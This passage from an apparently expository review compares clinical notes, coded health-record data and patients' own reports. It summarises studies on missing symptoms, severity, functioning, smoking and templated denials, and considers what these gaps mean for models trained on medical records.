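| Medications before admission (275,035 stays) | Emergency department list, for 116,387 stays |
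| Chief complaint (296,132 stays) | Emergency department entry, for 140,466 stays |

Allergies are the clearest case. MIMIC-IV has no allergy table, so an event such as "allergic to penicillin" will usually have no counterpart. But hospitals commonly keep allergies in a structured list, because prescribing software needs one to give warnings. A hospital may well also store "EF 55%", from the list of absent events, in a field that never reached MIMIC. EF stands for ejection fraction, the share of blood that the heart's main chamber pumps out with each beat, usually measured by ultrasound.

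The gap is even bigger for ordinary wards, because Johnson and colleagues took MIMIC-IV's bedside charting only from intensive care. If a nurse on an ordinary ward charted a patient's pain or mobility in a flowsheet, that entry would be missing from the public tables. A model trained on MIMIC lacks this information, so the 35.1% figure is a reasonable warning for anyone building one, but it is a poor estimate of what a hospital's own model would lack if it had access to every field.

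How software matches text to tables can also greatly change the result. Schwethelm and colleagues compared the diagnoses that doctors wrote in their summaries with the titles of the diagnosis codes from the same stay. When the wording had to be identical, 4.3% of the written diagnoses had a match. The share rose to 15.8% after they expanded abbreviations and removed phrases such as "unspecified", and to 44.9% when they accepted similar wording. Many of the remaining diagnoses were just phrased differently, or combined facts that the codes keep separate. Embeddings handle such differences better than comparing wording does, but researchers still have to choose a cut-off for a match, and that choice affects how many events count as absent.

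### Codes and text in Dutch general practice

Seinen and colleagues made a similar comparison on a far larger scale, using Dutch general practice records for 1.8 million patients from January 2021 to January 2024. The structured data included diagnoses, prescriptions, measurements, procedures and other observations. The text consisted of consultation notes, correspondence with hospitals and short comments, most of them attached to diagnosis codes.

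Software searched the text for medical terms and linked each one to a concept in a standard medical vocabulary. For each concept, it used embeddings to find the most similar structured entry in the same patient's record, then did the reverse for each structured entry. Seinen and colleagues labelled 1,764 pairs by hand to decide how similar two items must be to count as a match. The best cut-offs were between 0.55 and 0.65 on a scale where 1 means very similar, and they chose 0.65 to be cautious.

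| Comparison | Text concepts with a structured match | Structured entries with a match in the text |
|---|---|---|
| Within a patient's whole record | 13% (66.9 of 501.9 million) | 42% (55.1 of 132.1 million) |
| Within a single visit | 7% (11.3 of 155.7 million) | 25% (9.3 of 37.8 million) |

The two percentages in each row differ so much because the text and the structured data contain different numbers of items, and because several mentions in the text can match the same structured entry. Suppose a note contains ten concepts, two of which are mentions of high blood pressure, and the structured data contain two entries, a weight and a code for high blood pressure. Two of the ten text concepts (20%) have a match, and so does one of the two structured entries (50%).

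The text therefore covers more of the structured data than the structured data covers of the text, but neither comes close to replacing the other. More than half of the structured entries had no match in the text. Seinen and colleagues point out that measurements made at the practice may appear only as structured entries. Findings that a hospital reports in a letter are often not entered as structured data, much like the early mentions of rheumatoid arthritis in British practices.

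The overlap was much greater for diseases and other conditions. In whole records, 75% of coded conditions also appeared in the text, and 36% of conditions in the text had a match in the structured data. Conditions made up only about an eighth of the text concepts, so the 13% figure mostly reflects other kinds of content and doesn't measure how often Dutch doctors code their patients' diseases.

The balance between text and structured data also depends on the reason for the visit. The median number of structured entries was six for a type 2 diabetes visit and one for a depression visit. Across all visits of each kind, there were 1.18 text concepts per structured entry for diabetes and 11.61 for depression. Diabetes care produces many measurements that fit easily into fields, whereas a depression consultation is mainly conversation between patient and doctor.

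In the depression visits, 40% of the structured entries had a match in the text, but only 5% of the text concepts had a structured match. This may be because doctors typically enter one code for depression and then write at length about sleep, work and mood. The note is likely to mention the coded problem, but one code can match only a few of the concepts in a long note. A model that uses only the tables would have far less information about these patients than about those with diabetes, even though the same doctors keep both kinds of record.

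#### What the Dutch figures leave out

Seinen and colleagues excluded text concepts with a modifier, such as a negation, a reference to the past or a relative's illness. Their software extracted 635 million concepts from the patients' records, but the comparison used only 502 million, probably mainly because of this exclusion. The study therefore has no evidence about denials, the largest group of absent events that Kumar and colleagues identified. Including denials would probably have lowered the share of text concepts with a match, since few structured entries record that a symptom is absent.

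Some matches are also less informative than they look. Comments attached to diagnosis codes often repeat the diagnosis, which raises the share of codes with a match in the text. The comparison across whole records ignored dates, so a code from 2021 could match a note from 2023. The comparison by visit avoids that problem but misses laboratory results and letters that arrive between visits. The software can also extract the wrong concept or miss one, and with hundreds of millions of concepts, nobody could check more than a small sample.

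Dutch general practice also differs greatly from a hospital ward. The doctors choose their own codes, and no nurses chart vital signs every few hours. The study is good evidence that text and structured data overlap only partly across a very large population, but its percentages shouldn't be applied to a hospital stay like Mrs. Hale's.

### When notes and tables disagree

A table can also contain a row that contradicts the note. Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Error-Free EHRs*, built a benchmark for software that looks for such contradictions. It contains 105 notes, made up of discharge summaries, doctors' notes and nurses' notes. They come from MIMIC-III, an older version of the Boston database that still includes notes from the ward round and the bedside. Two people annotated each note independently, agreed on 88.8% of the labels, and then settled their differences.

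The annotators checked 8,042 items from the notes against the tables and labelled 2,195 (27%) as inconsistent. The rate was 42% in discharge summaries, compared with 16% in doctors' notes and 17% in nurses' notes. Discharge summaries cover the whole stay and are written from memory and earlier notes, so there are more chances for a date to be wrong. Across all three types of note, time errors made up 50.3% of the conflicts between individual fields, and value errors, such as a different dose or laboratory result, made up 30.5%.

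An item also counted as inconsistent if no record in the tables supported it. Such items made up 48.7% of the discrepancies overall and 57.5% of those in nurses' notes. Roughly 13% of all items therefore lacked support in the tables, well below the 35% of events that Kumar and colleagues found to be absent.

Much of that difference probably comes from what each group chose to count. Kwon and colleagues included only items that the tables have a place for, and left out past illnesses and future plans. Their annotators could also search the tables in several ways and use medical knowledge, so they may have found rows that automatic matching would miss. If the two results are roughly comparable, most absent events are missing because the tables have no suitable field for them, and better charting would help only with the smaller number that are missing because nobody filled in the field.

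The benchmark also shows that tables can record some denials. One note contains "No rash", and the bedside chart has a "Rash" item with "None" as a possible value, as well as a skin integrity item where "intact" means nearly the same thing. A table-only model could infer from either entry that the patient had no rash, if the ward's chart has such a row and a nurse filled it in.

Kwon and colleagues did not try to determine which record was right when a note and a table disagreed. A nurse may have charted a dose at the wrong time, or a doctor may have copied an old value into the summary. Finding out which is right requires a third source, such as the patient or someone who watched the visit.

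## Chart reviews of what codes miss

In a chart review, people read each patient's notes to answer a specific question, such as whether the patient had a fever, and researchers compare the answers with the codes. Kumar and colleagues instead looked for every event in a discharge summary and produced one broad estimate of how much of the text has no matching row in the coded data. A chart review covers only a few facts, but it gives a separate error rate for each, and human readers interpret the notes.

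### How researchers score a code

Researchers first write rules for the readers, such as whether to count a fever from last month or a cough listed only under past illnesses. The readers then label each chart, ideally without seeing the codes, and a second reader often labels some of the same charts to test how well the two agree. Finally, the researchers choose which codes count as a match and compare them with the readers' labels.

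This also gives specificity, which is the share of patients without the symptom who have no code for it, and negative predictive value (NPV), which is the share of patients without a code who don't have the symptom.

Mrs. Hale's codes would score well in a review of chest pain and breathlessness. Her notes record chest pain, and she has a code for it. They also record that she denied breathlessness, and she has no code for it, which counts as a correct negative. The missing code would count as correct even if nobody had asked about her breathing. High specificity therefore means that hospitals rarely code symptoms that patients don't have, not that the codes record denials.

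Reading charts by hand is slow, so these reviews tend to cover a few hundred or a few thousand patients. To cover more, researchers test a text-reading program on a sample of notes that people have already read, then run it on everyone's notes. The program's mistakes become part of the measured gap between codes and notes.

### Symptoms

Crabb, Lyons and colleagues (2020) reviewed the charts of 2,201 patients whom University of Utah Health tested for COVID-19 in March and April 2020 (*Comparison of International Classification of Diseases and Related Health Problems, Tenth Revision*). Seven reviewers divided the charts between them and labelled fever, cough and breathlessness as present, absent or not mentioned. The researchers then looked for codes for these symptoms from the same visit. When calculating accuracy, they counted unmentioned symptoms as absent.

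| Symptom | Present in the notes | Absent according to the notes | Not mentioned | Sensitivity of codes | Specificity of codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fever | 65.6% | 27.9% | 6.5% | 26% | 98% |
| Cough | 87.7% | 8.4% | 3.9% | 44% | 88% |
| Breathlessness | 63.6% | 26.1% | 10.3% | 24% | 97% |

Patients with a code for a symptom nearly always had the symptom (PPV 93% to 96%), but a missing code was very weak evidence that a patient didn't have it. Of the patients with no fever code, 59% had a fever, and of those with no cough code, 82% had a cough. According to the notes, more than a quarter of all patients had no fever, but in the codes these patients look the same as the many whose fever nobody coded.

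The rule that coders leave out symptoms that routinely accompany a diagnosed disease probably explains only part of why symptoms are missing from the codes. If it were the main reason, the codes would have captured a smaller share of symptoms in the 156 patients who tested positive than in those who tested negative. But sensitivity was the same in both groups for fever (26%) and cough (44%). It was lower in patients who tested positive only for breathlessness, at 17% compared with 24% in the rest. A simpler explanation is that at least half the visits had no more than one diagnosis code, which is too few to record three symptoms.

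Most of these patients never stayed in hospital. Among the 97 who did, sensitivity was 39% for fever, 41% for cough and 36% for breathlessness. The group is small, so these figures are uncertain. The true figure for fever could plausibly be anywhere from 28% to 52%. About a third of the 97 had their test elsewhere and entered hospital within the next two weeks, sometimes under a separate visit number, so the comparison may have missed some codes from the hospital stay.

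In children and young people, codes missed some symptoms far more often than others. McMurry, Zipursky and colleagues had reviewers label 11 symptoms in 226 emergency notes from Boston Children's Hospital for *Moving Biosurveillance Beyond Coded Data Using AI for Symptom Detection* (2024). The researchers scored the diagnosis codes and a text-reading program against those labels.

| Symptom | Sensitivity of codes | Sensitivity of the program |
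|---|---|---|
| Fever or chills | 54.5% | 98.7% |
| Headache | 39.5% | 84.2% |
| Nausea or vomiting | 38.3% | 95.0% |
| Cough | 37.7% | 100% |
| Diarrhoea | 36.0% | 88.0% |
| Breathlessness | 25.8% | 80.6% |
| Sore throat | 12.0% | 96.0% |
| Muscle or body aches | 11.8% | 100% |
| Loss of taste or smell | 9.1% | 100% |
| Fatigue | 3.1% | 90.6% |
| Congestion or runny nose | 2.1% | 87.2% |

Across all 11 symptoms, the codes had a sensitivity of 30.0% and a specificity of 99.4%, compared with 93.0% and 91.7% for the program. The program found far more symptoms, but about 30% of those it reported were wrong according to the reviewers, compared with 9% of those in the codes.

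The researchers used the program to find at least 30 notes that mentioned each symptom, so rare symptoms count for more in the overall figures than they would in a random sample of notes. The test may also overstate how well the program performs, because notes in which it missed a symptom were less likely to be included. This selection method matters less for estimates of the codes' sensitivity for any one symptom.

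McMurry and colleagues then compared the program with the codes for all patients with COVID-19 seen at the same emergency department over 27 months. In an average month, the program found no symptoms in 6% of visits, while the codes listed none in 38%. A model that used only the codes would treat that 38% as symptom-free.

The gap also varies between hospitals. McMurry, Phelan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Symptom Identification From Clinical Text*, tested general-purpose language models on 202 notes from the Boston hospital and 308 notes from 21 emergency departments in Indiana. They measured accuracy with the F1 score, which combines PPV and sensitivity:

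F1 = 2 × PPV × sensitivity / (PPV + sensitivity)

The codes had an F1 score of 45.1% in Boston and 26.9% in Indiana. GPT-4, now an old model, scored 91.4% and 94.0% using the notes, so the Indiana notes contained symptoms that the codes lacked. If the Indiana codes had a PPV of about 90%, as in the earlier Boston sample, their F1 score implies a sensitivity of only about 16%. Local coding habits may not fully explain the difference between the sites, because the Indiana patients were of all ages and the Boston patients were 21 or younger.

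### Severity

Heart failure is a useful test of how well codes record severity because reviewers can compare the code with the ejection fraction, a number measured by ultrasound. Doctors use this number to divide heart failure into types. In systolic heart failure, the heart squeezes too weakly, and the ejection fraction is usually 40% or lower. In diastolic heart failure, the heart fills poorly, but the ejection fraction is usually 50% or higher.

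In *Relationship Between Left Ventricular Ejection Fraction and ICD‐10 Codes* (2024), Gluckman, Chiu and colleagues examined 49,772 hospital stays for heart failure in a large health system in the western United States. All the patients had a scan in the three months before discharge. The main diagnosis code stated the type of heart failure in only about one stay in ten. In those stays, the code was usually right. The ejection fraction was 40% or lower in 86.2% of patients with a systolic code, and 50% or higher in 94.0% of those with a diastolic code.

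In the other 44,428 stays, the main code was for heart failure with high blood pressure, with or without kidney disease. About 42% of these patients had an ejection fraction of 40% or lower, and 50% had one of 50% or higher. The main code therefore gives almost no information about how well the heart was pumping.

However, under the coding guidelines, coders should add a second code for the type of heart failure in these patients, and Gluckman and colleagues looked only at the first. A researcher with the full list of codes may be able to find the type. But that code would not distinguish an ejection fraction of 15% from one of 38%, a difference that could matter a great deal to the patient.

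Codes can also identify a disease without showing that it has suddenly got worse. Acute decompensated heart failure, for example, is a worsening of heart failure that often brings patients to hospital. *Derivation and validation of a computable phenotype for acute decompensated heart failure* compared manual chart review with ICD-9 codes, which American hospitals used until 2015. Across three groups of patients, 95.5% to 97.5% of those with the condition had some code for heart failure, but only 42% to 53% had a code for acute heart failure.

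The broader set of codes was less specific, at 79.4% to 91.3% compared with 95.6% to 98.6% for the acute codes, because it also picked up patients whose heart failure was stable. A developer who wants to predict deterioration would have to choose between missing about half the cases and including many patients who had not deteriorated.

The stroke scores in ICD-10-CM come from the National Institutes of Health Stroke Scale, which runs from 0 to 42, with higher scores for more severe strokes. *Trends and disparities in NIHSS reporting and outcomes in acute ischemic stroke* (Malhotra, Kiss and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often American hospitals coded a score between May 2016 and December 2022 for patients with a stroke caused by a blocked artery. The estimates are based on a sample of about a fifth of the country's hospital discharges.

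| Patients | Estimated stays | Share with a coded score |
|---|---|---|
| All | 4,558,909 | 42.4% |
| Routine discharge | 1,468,159 | 47.2% |
| Died in hospital | 325,360 | 25.4% |
| Received a clot-dissolving drug and a procedure to remove the clot | 77,230 | 74.3% |
| Received neither | 3,928,299 | 38.4% |
| Rural hospital | 328,640 | 27.6% |
| Urban teaching hospital | 3,406,309 | 45.2% |

Reporting of stroke scores rose from 14.3% of stays in December 2016 to 56.3% in December 2022, with most of the increase before mid-2019. If a trajectory model were trained on all these years, the later records would contain far more scores, even if strokes had not changed.

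Patients who died were much less likely to have a coded score than those who went home. Among patients with a score, the median was 19 for those who died and 4 overall. The codes therefore seem to omit severity most often for some of the most severely ill patients. Some may have died before anyone could complete the examination, but Malhotra and colleagues didn't read the charts, so they couldn't check.

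The 42.4% figure is not the sensitivity of the codes, because doctors may never have scored some of the remaining patients, leaving the coders no score to record. To calculate sensitivity, reviewers would have to find out how many charts contained a score.

### Problems that have ended

A problem that ended long ago can still look current in structured data, for example on the problem list. This is a list of a patient's conditions that clinicians are supposed to keep up to date. It carries over from one visit to the next, unlike the codes a hospital assigns at discharge.

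*Current state of electronic problems lists in primary care* (Nair, Bekker and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 103 studies and found that problem lists often contain outdated or duplicate entries. In one study of injured children, staff mostly added problems and seldom marked them as resolved or deleted them. In a large American study of primary care, diagnoses stayed on the list far longer than the illnesses would normally last. Another study found that lists were no shorter when clinicians had ticked a box to say they had reviewed them.

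These studies show more clearly that problem lists are poorly maintained than that their entries were wrong to begin with. A sore throat still listed after a year is almost certainly out of date, but someone would have to read the notes or ask the patient to know whether a condition such as depression is still present. Problem lists also omit conditions. Nair and colleagues put missing chronic conditions at 30% to 50%, but they base this range on two studies of Canadian primary care.

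Auditors read the clinical notes for *CMS Potentially Overpaid Medicare Advantage Organizations $462 Million* (2026), an audit by the inspector general's office of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG). The audit examined private insurers that cover people on Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over. Medicare pays these insurers more for members with serious diagnoses.

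HHS OIG auditors started with 240,401 members who had a code for an acute stroke from a doctor's visit in 2020, but none from a hospital that year. The codes were suspicious because an acute stroke needs prompt hospital treatment. The auditors examined a random sample of 97 members and found no support for any of the codes in the visit records. In 68 cases, the notes described a previous stroke. One member's notes listed a stroke from April 2019 under past medical history. For four members, the insurers could not find the records.

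ICD-10-CM has a separate code for a history of stroke, but that code brings no extra payment under this scheme. The audit doesn't show whether doctors or insurers chose the acute code for that reason or by mistake. Either way, a trajectory model trained on these codes without correction would treat the patient as having had a new stroke in 2020.

The auditors found errors in all 97 cases, but they had deliberately chosen a suspicious group, so the result doesn't show that all stroke codes are wrong. The group was still large, with 240,401 cases, or about 31% of the 773,999 members HHS OIG counted with an acute stroke code from any source in 2020. Because the sample was random, most codes in that group are probably unsupported. Other records could still support a few, since the auditors read only those from the visits that produced the codes.

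Even among the types of code that auditors had singled out as high-risk, stroke codes were especially likely to lack support. According to HHS OIG's *Toolkit to Help Decrease Improper Payments in Medicare Advantage*, about 70% of all high-risk codes in audits up to November 2023 lacked support. In the audits that HHS OIG had issued by September 2025, 1,146 of 1,185 acute stroke codes (97%) lacked it.

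### Cause

A stroke code can include how the artery was blocked. In an embolic stroke, a clot or other material travels to the artery from elsewhere in the body, often the heart, while in a thrombotic stroke the clot forms in the artery itself. The difference can affect which treatment a patient needs to prevent another stroke.

Malhotra and colleagues found that 21.4% of stays with a coded stroke score had a code for an embolic stroke and 6.4% had one for a thrombotic stroke. The codes left the mechanism unspecified in the remaining 72.1%. They also left the affected artery unspecified in 47.3%, even though brain scans often show it.

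The 72.1% is an upper limit on what coding lost in these stays, because the unspecified code is sometimes accurate. Doctors cannot always establish the mechanism of a stroke, and some patients go home while heart tests are still pending. A chart review could separate these patients from those whose doctors named a cause that was not coded.

Side effects of medicines are harder to study by chart review, because the notes may not mention them either. *A better system* reports a trial of a checklist that helps staff look for possible side effects in general-practice patients. The first time staff used it, they identified 388 problems in 27 patients, 357 of which were missing from the medical records. The most common included pain and breathlessness, which can have many causes other than a medicine, so some of the 357 may not have been side effects. The trial still shows how much a reviewer could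 miss by relying on the chart. Similarly, a chart review would not have found Mrs. Hale's ibuprofen if her doctor had not asked about shop-bought medicines.

### Functioning

Structured data seldom include information like Mrs. Hale's loss of mobility. Schiltz, Foradori and colleagues (2020), in *Functional Measures Are Severely Under-Captured in Electronic Health Records*, searched for six categories of functioning in the structured data of 5,224,530 adults aged 65 and over. The data covered 2017 to 2019 and came from 27 American health systems with 360 hospitals.

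| Category | Share of patients with an entry |
|---|---|
| Activities of daily living, such as washing and dressing | 4.2% |
| Mobility | 3.2% |
| Gross motor skills | 2.4% |
| Fine motor skills | 0% |
| Large muscle function | 0% |
| Instrumental activities of daily living, such as shopping and managing money | 0% |

These figures are shares of all patients, not sensitivities. Many people over 65 can dress and walk without help, so even a perfect system would show no limitation for them. To estimate sensitivity, a researcher needs to know how many patients truly have difficulty. If 20% had difficulty with daily activities, the structured data could have identified at most 21% of them (4.2 divided by 20). If only 5% did, the maximum would be 84%. Schiltz and colleagues judged the entries too few after comparing them with published estimates of how common such difficulties are, but they did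 not review charts.

The researchers also had to translate each hospital's data into a standard vocabulary. A nurse's flowsheet entry about walking would count only if it reached the shared database and matched one of the chosen terms. Some hospitals may therefore have had more information about mobility than these figures show. The zeros in particular could reflect both what nurses charted and how the database was built.

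Free text can describe functioning in far more detail than codes. For *Linking Free Text Documentation of Functioning and Disability to the ICF* (2021), Newman-Griffis, Camacho Maldonado and colleagues had experts mark every description of mobility in 289 documents from American disability claims. The experts found 2,455 descriptions, more than eight per document. In another 329 documents, they found 3,990 descriptions of self-care and domestic life.

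These numbers would be much lower for ordinary hospital notes. The mobility documents were reports by examiners who assessed people claiming disability benefits at the government's request, and the researchers chose reports likely to discuss movement. But the documents show what a yes-or-no field for mobility would lose. Newman-Griffis and colleagues give the example of two people with moderate difficulty walking. One has stiff knees but can manage an office job, while the other has back pain and has had to give up hiking.

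### Social circumstances and smoking

Structured data capture patients' social circumstances better than their functioning, at least at some hospitals. In *Leveraging natural language processing to augment structured social determinants of health data*, Lybarger, Dobbins and colleagues (2023) ran a text-reading program on notes from 225,089 patients. Of the patients with homelessness recorded in either the notes or the structured data, 32% had it only in the notes. The figure was 19% for current tobacco use and 10% for drug use.

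Most of these patients therefore had a structured entry. The program also had an F1 score of 0.86 on test notes, so some of the extra cases may be false. The researchers chose patients whose notes had a section on social history, so the results may not apply to patients whose doctors never asked about it.

In *Using Natural Language Processing of Clinical Notes*, Yang, Gu and colleagues (2026) compared a structured tobacco field with 19.2 million notes for 503,025 patients of a Massachusetts health system. The field identified 33.9% of the patients as current or former smokers. Adding the notes raised this to 43.9%, an increase of 50,318 people. The researchers checked 15 of the added patients by hand, and 14 had smoked.

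This gap may be due more to wrong entries than to empty fields. Yang and colleagues say the tobacco field was available for every patient, with the options "never", "current user" and "quit/former user". If so, most of the 50,318 patients whose notes described them as smokers presumably had "never" in that field. A developer who checked only for missing values would miss these errors.

For obesity, however, the researchers identified more patients from the structured data (33.8%), by calculating body mass index from height and weight, than from the notes (24.1%). Combining the two sources raised the figure to 40.3%, but the text-reading program was less reliable for obesity, and only 18 of the 24 added patients whom the researchers checked were truly obese. Structured data can therefore be the better source when they contain a direct measurement.

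### Where codes do well

The choice of table also matters for detecting obesity. *Accuracy of the electronic health record's problem list in describing multimorbidity* compares problem lists with chart reviews for emergency patients with heart failure. The lists included obesity for only 28.6% of the patients who had it. A model that used only the problem list would miss most cases of obesity in this group, but one that used height and weight could identify many of them.

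The lists' sensitivity was higher, between 75% and 81%, for most of the other common conditions. The exceptions were deficiency anaemia (69.7%), diseases of the brain's blood vessels (57.1%) and depression (51%). Specificity was at least 96.7% for all ten of the most common conditions. As with symptoms, an entry was strong evidence that the patient had the condition, but a missing entry was much weaker evidence against it.

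Codes miss the least when a clear test result confirms the main reason for a hospital stay. *Administrative data ICD-10 diagnostic codes identifies most lab-confirmed SARS-CoV-2 admissions* covers Canadian emergency patients from March 2020 to August 2021. Among patients who tested positive for COVID-19, the diagnosis code identified 93.6% of those admitted to hospital and 83.0% of those who went home. In the Utah patients, codes identified only 24% to 44% of the symptoms that might have led a doctor to order the test.

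Like some diagnoses, major procedures are probably coded well, since they leave a clear record and hospitals bill for them. A developer can therefore reasonably use codes to find patients who had COVID-19 or an operation. Codes are much less suitable for showing how breathless a patient was before the operation or whether they could walk afterwards.

### Why results differ so much between studies

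The sensitivity of codes can vary widely even for a single disease. *Characteristics of influenza, SARS-CoV-2, and RSV surveillance systems that utilise ICD-coded data*, a systematic review, reports that the sensitivity of influenza codes ranged from 6.6% to 79.9% in five studies of hospital admissions. For the COVID-19 code, sensitivity ranged only from 92.6% to 98.4% in three studies.

Differences in testing may explain part of this contrast. During the pandemic, many hospitals routinely tested patients for COVID-19 and had a new code specifically for it. With influenza, a doctor may not order a test, or the result may arrive too late for the coder to use.

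Studies also differ in which codes they use to define a condition and what they check those codes against. *A diagnostic accuracy study validating cardiovascular ICD-9-CM codes in healthcare administrative databases* describes an earlier review in which the sensitivity of hospital codes for heart failure ranged from 29% to 89%. The studies in that review used 70 different codes to define heart failure. Across this and two similar reviews, some researchers checked the codes against chart reviews, and others against disease registries, patients' own reports or a single ejection fraction. A patient can have heart failure with a normal ejection fraction, so a researcher who relied on that number alone would count some correct codes as errors.

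A developer therefore can't assume that a sensitivity from a published study applies to another hospital. Reviewing a few hundred local charts would give a better estimate, provided the reviewers include patients with and without the code. If they read only the charts of patients who have the code, they can calculate its PPV but can't find the patients it missed.

### When the chart is incomplete or wrong

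All these comparisons treat the notes as correct, or at least as the best evidence available. Crabb and colleagues call their charts a "reference standard" rather than the stronger "gold standard" because doctors don't write down every symptom, a particular concern at busy drive-through test sites. If a patient had a cough that nobody recorded, the reviewers would have counted the missing code as correct.

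Crabb and colleagues tested how much unmentioned symptoms could matter by repeating the calculation as if all of them had been present. The sensitivity of the codes fell only slightly, from 26% to 25% for fever, from 44% to 43% for cough and from 24% to 21% for breathlessness. The calculation could not account for errors in the notes, such as "no cough" written about a patient who was coughing.

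## Checks of both records against patients, observed visits and expert diagnosis

To catch an error like that, researchers need evidence from outside the record. They can ask patients about their symptoms, record what happens during a visit, or have specialists make the diagnosis again.

### Patients' own reports

Mass General Brigham, a health system in Massachusetts, asks patients to complete a symptom questionnaire before a yearly check-up, either online or on a tablet in the waiting room. Castro, Crookes and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Patient Self-Reported Symptoms and SNOMED/ICD-10-CM Codes*, compared the answers from 427,329 visits with the codes for those visits. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa (κ), which allows for matches that would happen by chance:

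κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A κ of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. For chest pain, the figures imply that the questionnaires and codes agreed at about 96% of visits, mainly because most patients had neither the symptom nor the code. Chance alone would produce about 94.3% agreement, so κ is only 0.30.

| Symptom | Patients reporting it | Patients with a code | Share of reports with a code | Share of codes with a report | κ |
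|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety | 11.2% | 17% | 46% | 30% | 0.27 |
| Depression | 9.5% | 10.7% | 37% | 33% | 0.27 |
| Headaches | 15.0% | 6.2% | 24% | 58% | 0.28 |
| Chest pain | 4.0% | 1.8% | 23% | 51% | 0.30 |
| Palpitations | 7.0% | 2.4% | 22% | 64% | 0.31 |
| Joint pain | 28.5% | 7.7% | 18% | 67% | 0.19 |
| Cough | 5.6% | 1.3% | 15% | 64% | 0.22 |
| Sleep disturbance | 21.8% | 7.1% | 15% | 45% | 0.13 |
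| Dizziness | 7.1% | 1.6% | 14% | 61% | 0.20 |
| Breathlessness | 5.8% | 1.1% | 12% | 63% | 0.18 |
| Confusion | 1.8% | 0.9% | 9% | 19% | 0.12 |
| Diarrhoea | 7.3% | 0.7% | 7% | 75% | 0.12 |
| Constipation | 8.9% | 0.7% | 3% | 38% | 0.04 |
| Suicidal thoughts | 0.9% | 0.02% | 2% | 66% | 0.04 |

Codes missed most symptoms, as they did in the chart reviews, but a code was also weaker evidence that the patient had the symptom. In the Utah charts, at least 93% of patients with a symptom code had the symptom, whereas here 64% of those with a cough code reported a cough. Some of that drop isn't due to errors. Patients could answer up to five days before the visit, and PPV (the share of coded patients who have the symptom) falls when a symptom is rarer. About 6% of these patients reported a cough, while 88% of the Utah patients had one in their notes.

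Anxiety and depression were the only conditions that were coded more often than patients reported them. A patient whose treatment is working may have few symptoms but still need the code.

A British comparison found even fewer codes. In *Recording of patients' mental health and quality of life-related outcomes*, Carreira, Williams and colleagues (2022) sent questionnaires to women registered with general practices, then searched the previous two years of each participant's coded record. Of the 608 women who took part, 356 had survived breast cancer.

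| Problem reported by the patient | Women reporting it | With a matching code | With a relevant prescription |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked anxiety | 118 | 2 | 59 |
| Marked depression | 26 | 0 | 17 |
| Fatigue | 157 | 0 | Not examined |
| Problems with memory or concentration | 93 | 0 | 0 |
| Social avoidance | 82 | 0 | Not examined |

For pain, the researchers counted either a code or a painkiller prescription as a match, and found a match for 92 of the 123 women who reported severe distress. Prescriptions therefore revealed some problems that had no code, though an antidepressant may have been prescribed for pain or insomnia rather than depression. Doctors may also have recorded problems in free text, which the researchers could not access, so the zeros don't show that doctors were unaware of them. Some doctors used vague codes such as "mood observations", which the researchers could not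 match to a specific problem.

Codes also missed problems with daily functioning. *No date for the PROM* compared patients' reports with clinical codes. In one group of clinics, 36% of patients reported a risk of falling, and the codes identified 8% of them. In another group, 47% reported a risk, and the codes identified 5% of them.

Notes also miss symptoms that patients report. *Concordance Between Patient-Reported and Clinically Documented Symptoms in Acute Myeloid Leukemia* (Chae, Bae and colleagues, 2026) compared the symptoms reported by 31 hospital patients with those in their notes and nursing flowsheets. Lack of energy appeared in the records of 87% of patients, the same share that reported it. But 17 patients said they felt sad, and clinicians had documented sadness in only two. Staff may routinely ask about tiredness during cancer treatment but leave patients to bring up their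 mood.

Medical records can omit even severe symptoms. In *Making Symptoms Visible*, children with cancer rated their own symptoms. When they reported severe pain, their medical records mentioned it for 62.5% of the reports made in hospital and 22% of those made at home. The clinical team did not see the children's scores at the time, so nobody had told them about some of the pain missing from the records.

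Notes can also record pain that a patient no longer has. In *Symptom Burden in Long-Term Survivors of Head and Neck Cancer*, charts mentioned pain for 75% of the patients who reported it, but also for 54% of those who said they had none. For the other symptoms, the charts identified only 4% to 36% of the patients affected.

### Denials of symptoms that nobody asked about

Emergency notes usually include a review of systems, a list of symptoms grouped by body system, such as the heart or the skin. Many doctors fill it in from a template that already contains denials such as "denies chest pain", so that phrase may appear in a note even if the doctor never asked about chest pain.

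Berdahl, Moran and colleagues (2019), in *Concordance Between Electronic Clinical Documentation and Physicians’ Observed Behavior*, measured how often this happens. Observers followed nine emergency doctors in specialist training through 180 patient visits at two American hospitals. They audio-recorded the conversations and ticked off each step of the physical examination on a form. The doctors believed the study was about how they spent their time.

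The notes listed a median of 14 body systems, but the recordings contained questions or remarks about only five. The recordings confirmed 755 of 1,961 documented systems (38.5%). That count includes visits where the doctor wrote only that all other systems were negative, which the researchers treated as a statement about all 14. Without those statements, the recordings confirmed 54.2%. For physical examinations, observers confirmed 53.2% of the systems for which the note described something they could have seen.

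These percentages don't measure how reliable a single denial is. If a doctor asked only about palpitations but the note also denied chest pain, the heart would still count as confirmed. On the other hand, observers may have missed some conversations. All nine doctors came from one training programme, and American payment rules at the time rewarded long lists.

A written denial can also be true even if nobody asked the question, since most patients don't have most symptoms, but then it adds no information about that patient. Suppose 20% of a group of patients are breathless, but only 2% of those who deny it when asked. If half of the written denials come from a template and the doctor never asked, about 11% of the patients with a denial will be breathless. A model trained on these notes would learn the 11% figure and apply it to every patient with a denial, which overestimates the risk for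 those who answered the question and underestimates it for the rest.

Observers could confirm documented examinations much more often when they were relevant to the patient's complaint. Among patients with chest pain or breathlessness, they could not confirm 4 of 38 documented heart and lung examinations (11%), compared with 22 of 26 examinations of the ears, nose and throat (85%). If the same pattern holds for doctors' questions about symptoms, Mrs. Hale's denial of breathlessness is fairly reliable because her doctor was investigating chest pain, while a denial of hearing loss in the same note would be less reliable.

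Denials were the largest group of events that Kumar and colleagues could not find in the tables. If some of these denials came from templates, the count overstates how much real evidence the tables leave out.

### Omissions and copied text

On a surgical ward round, a senior doctor usually leads the discussion while a junior doctor writes the note. *Lost in transcription* (Treloar, Ting and colleagues, 2025) compared video recordings of 135 of these bedside visits at two Australian hospitals with the notes. Of 1,230 points that clinicians rated as important to the patient's care, the notes recorded 67.6% correctly and 4.1% incorrectly, and omitted 28.3%. Accuracy ranged from 35.5% to 88.9% depending on which junior doctor wrote the note, so two equally ill patients could have very different notes.

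In one error, the patient said, "I still feel nauseous", but the note read "Denies nausea or vomiting". A model could not detect this error from the note.

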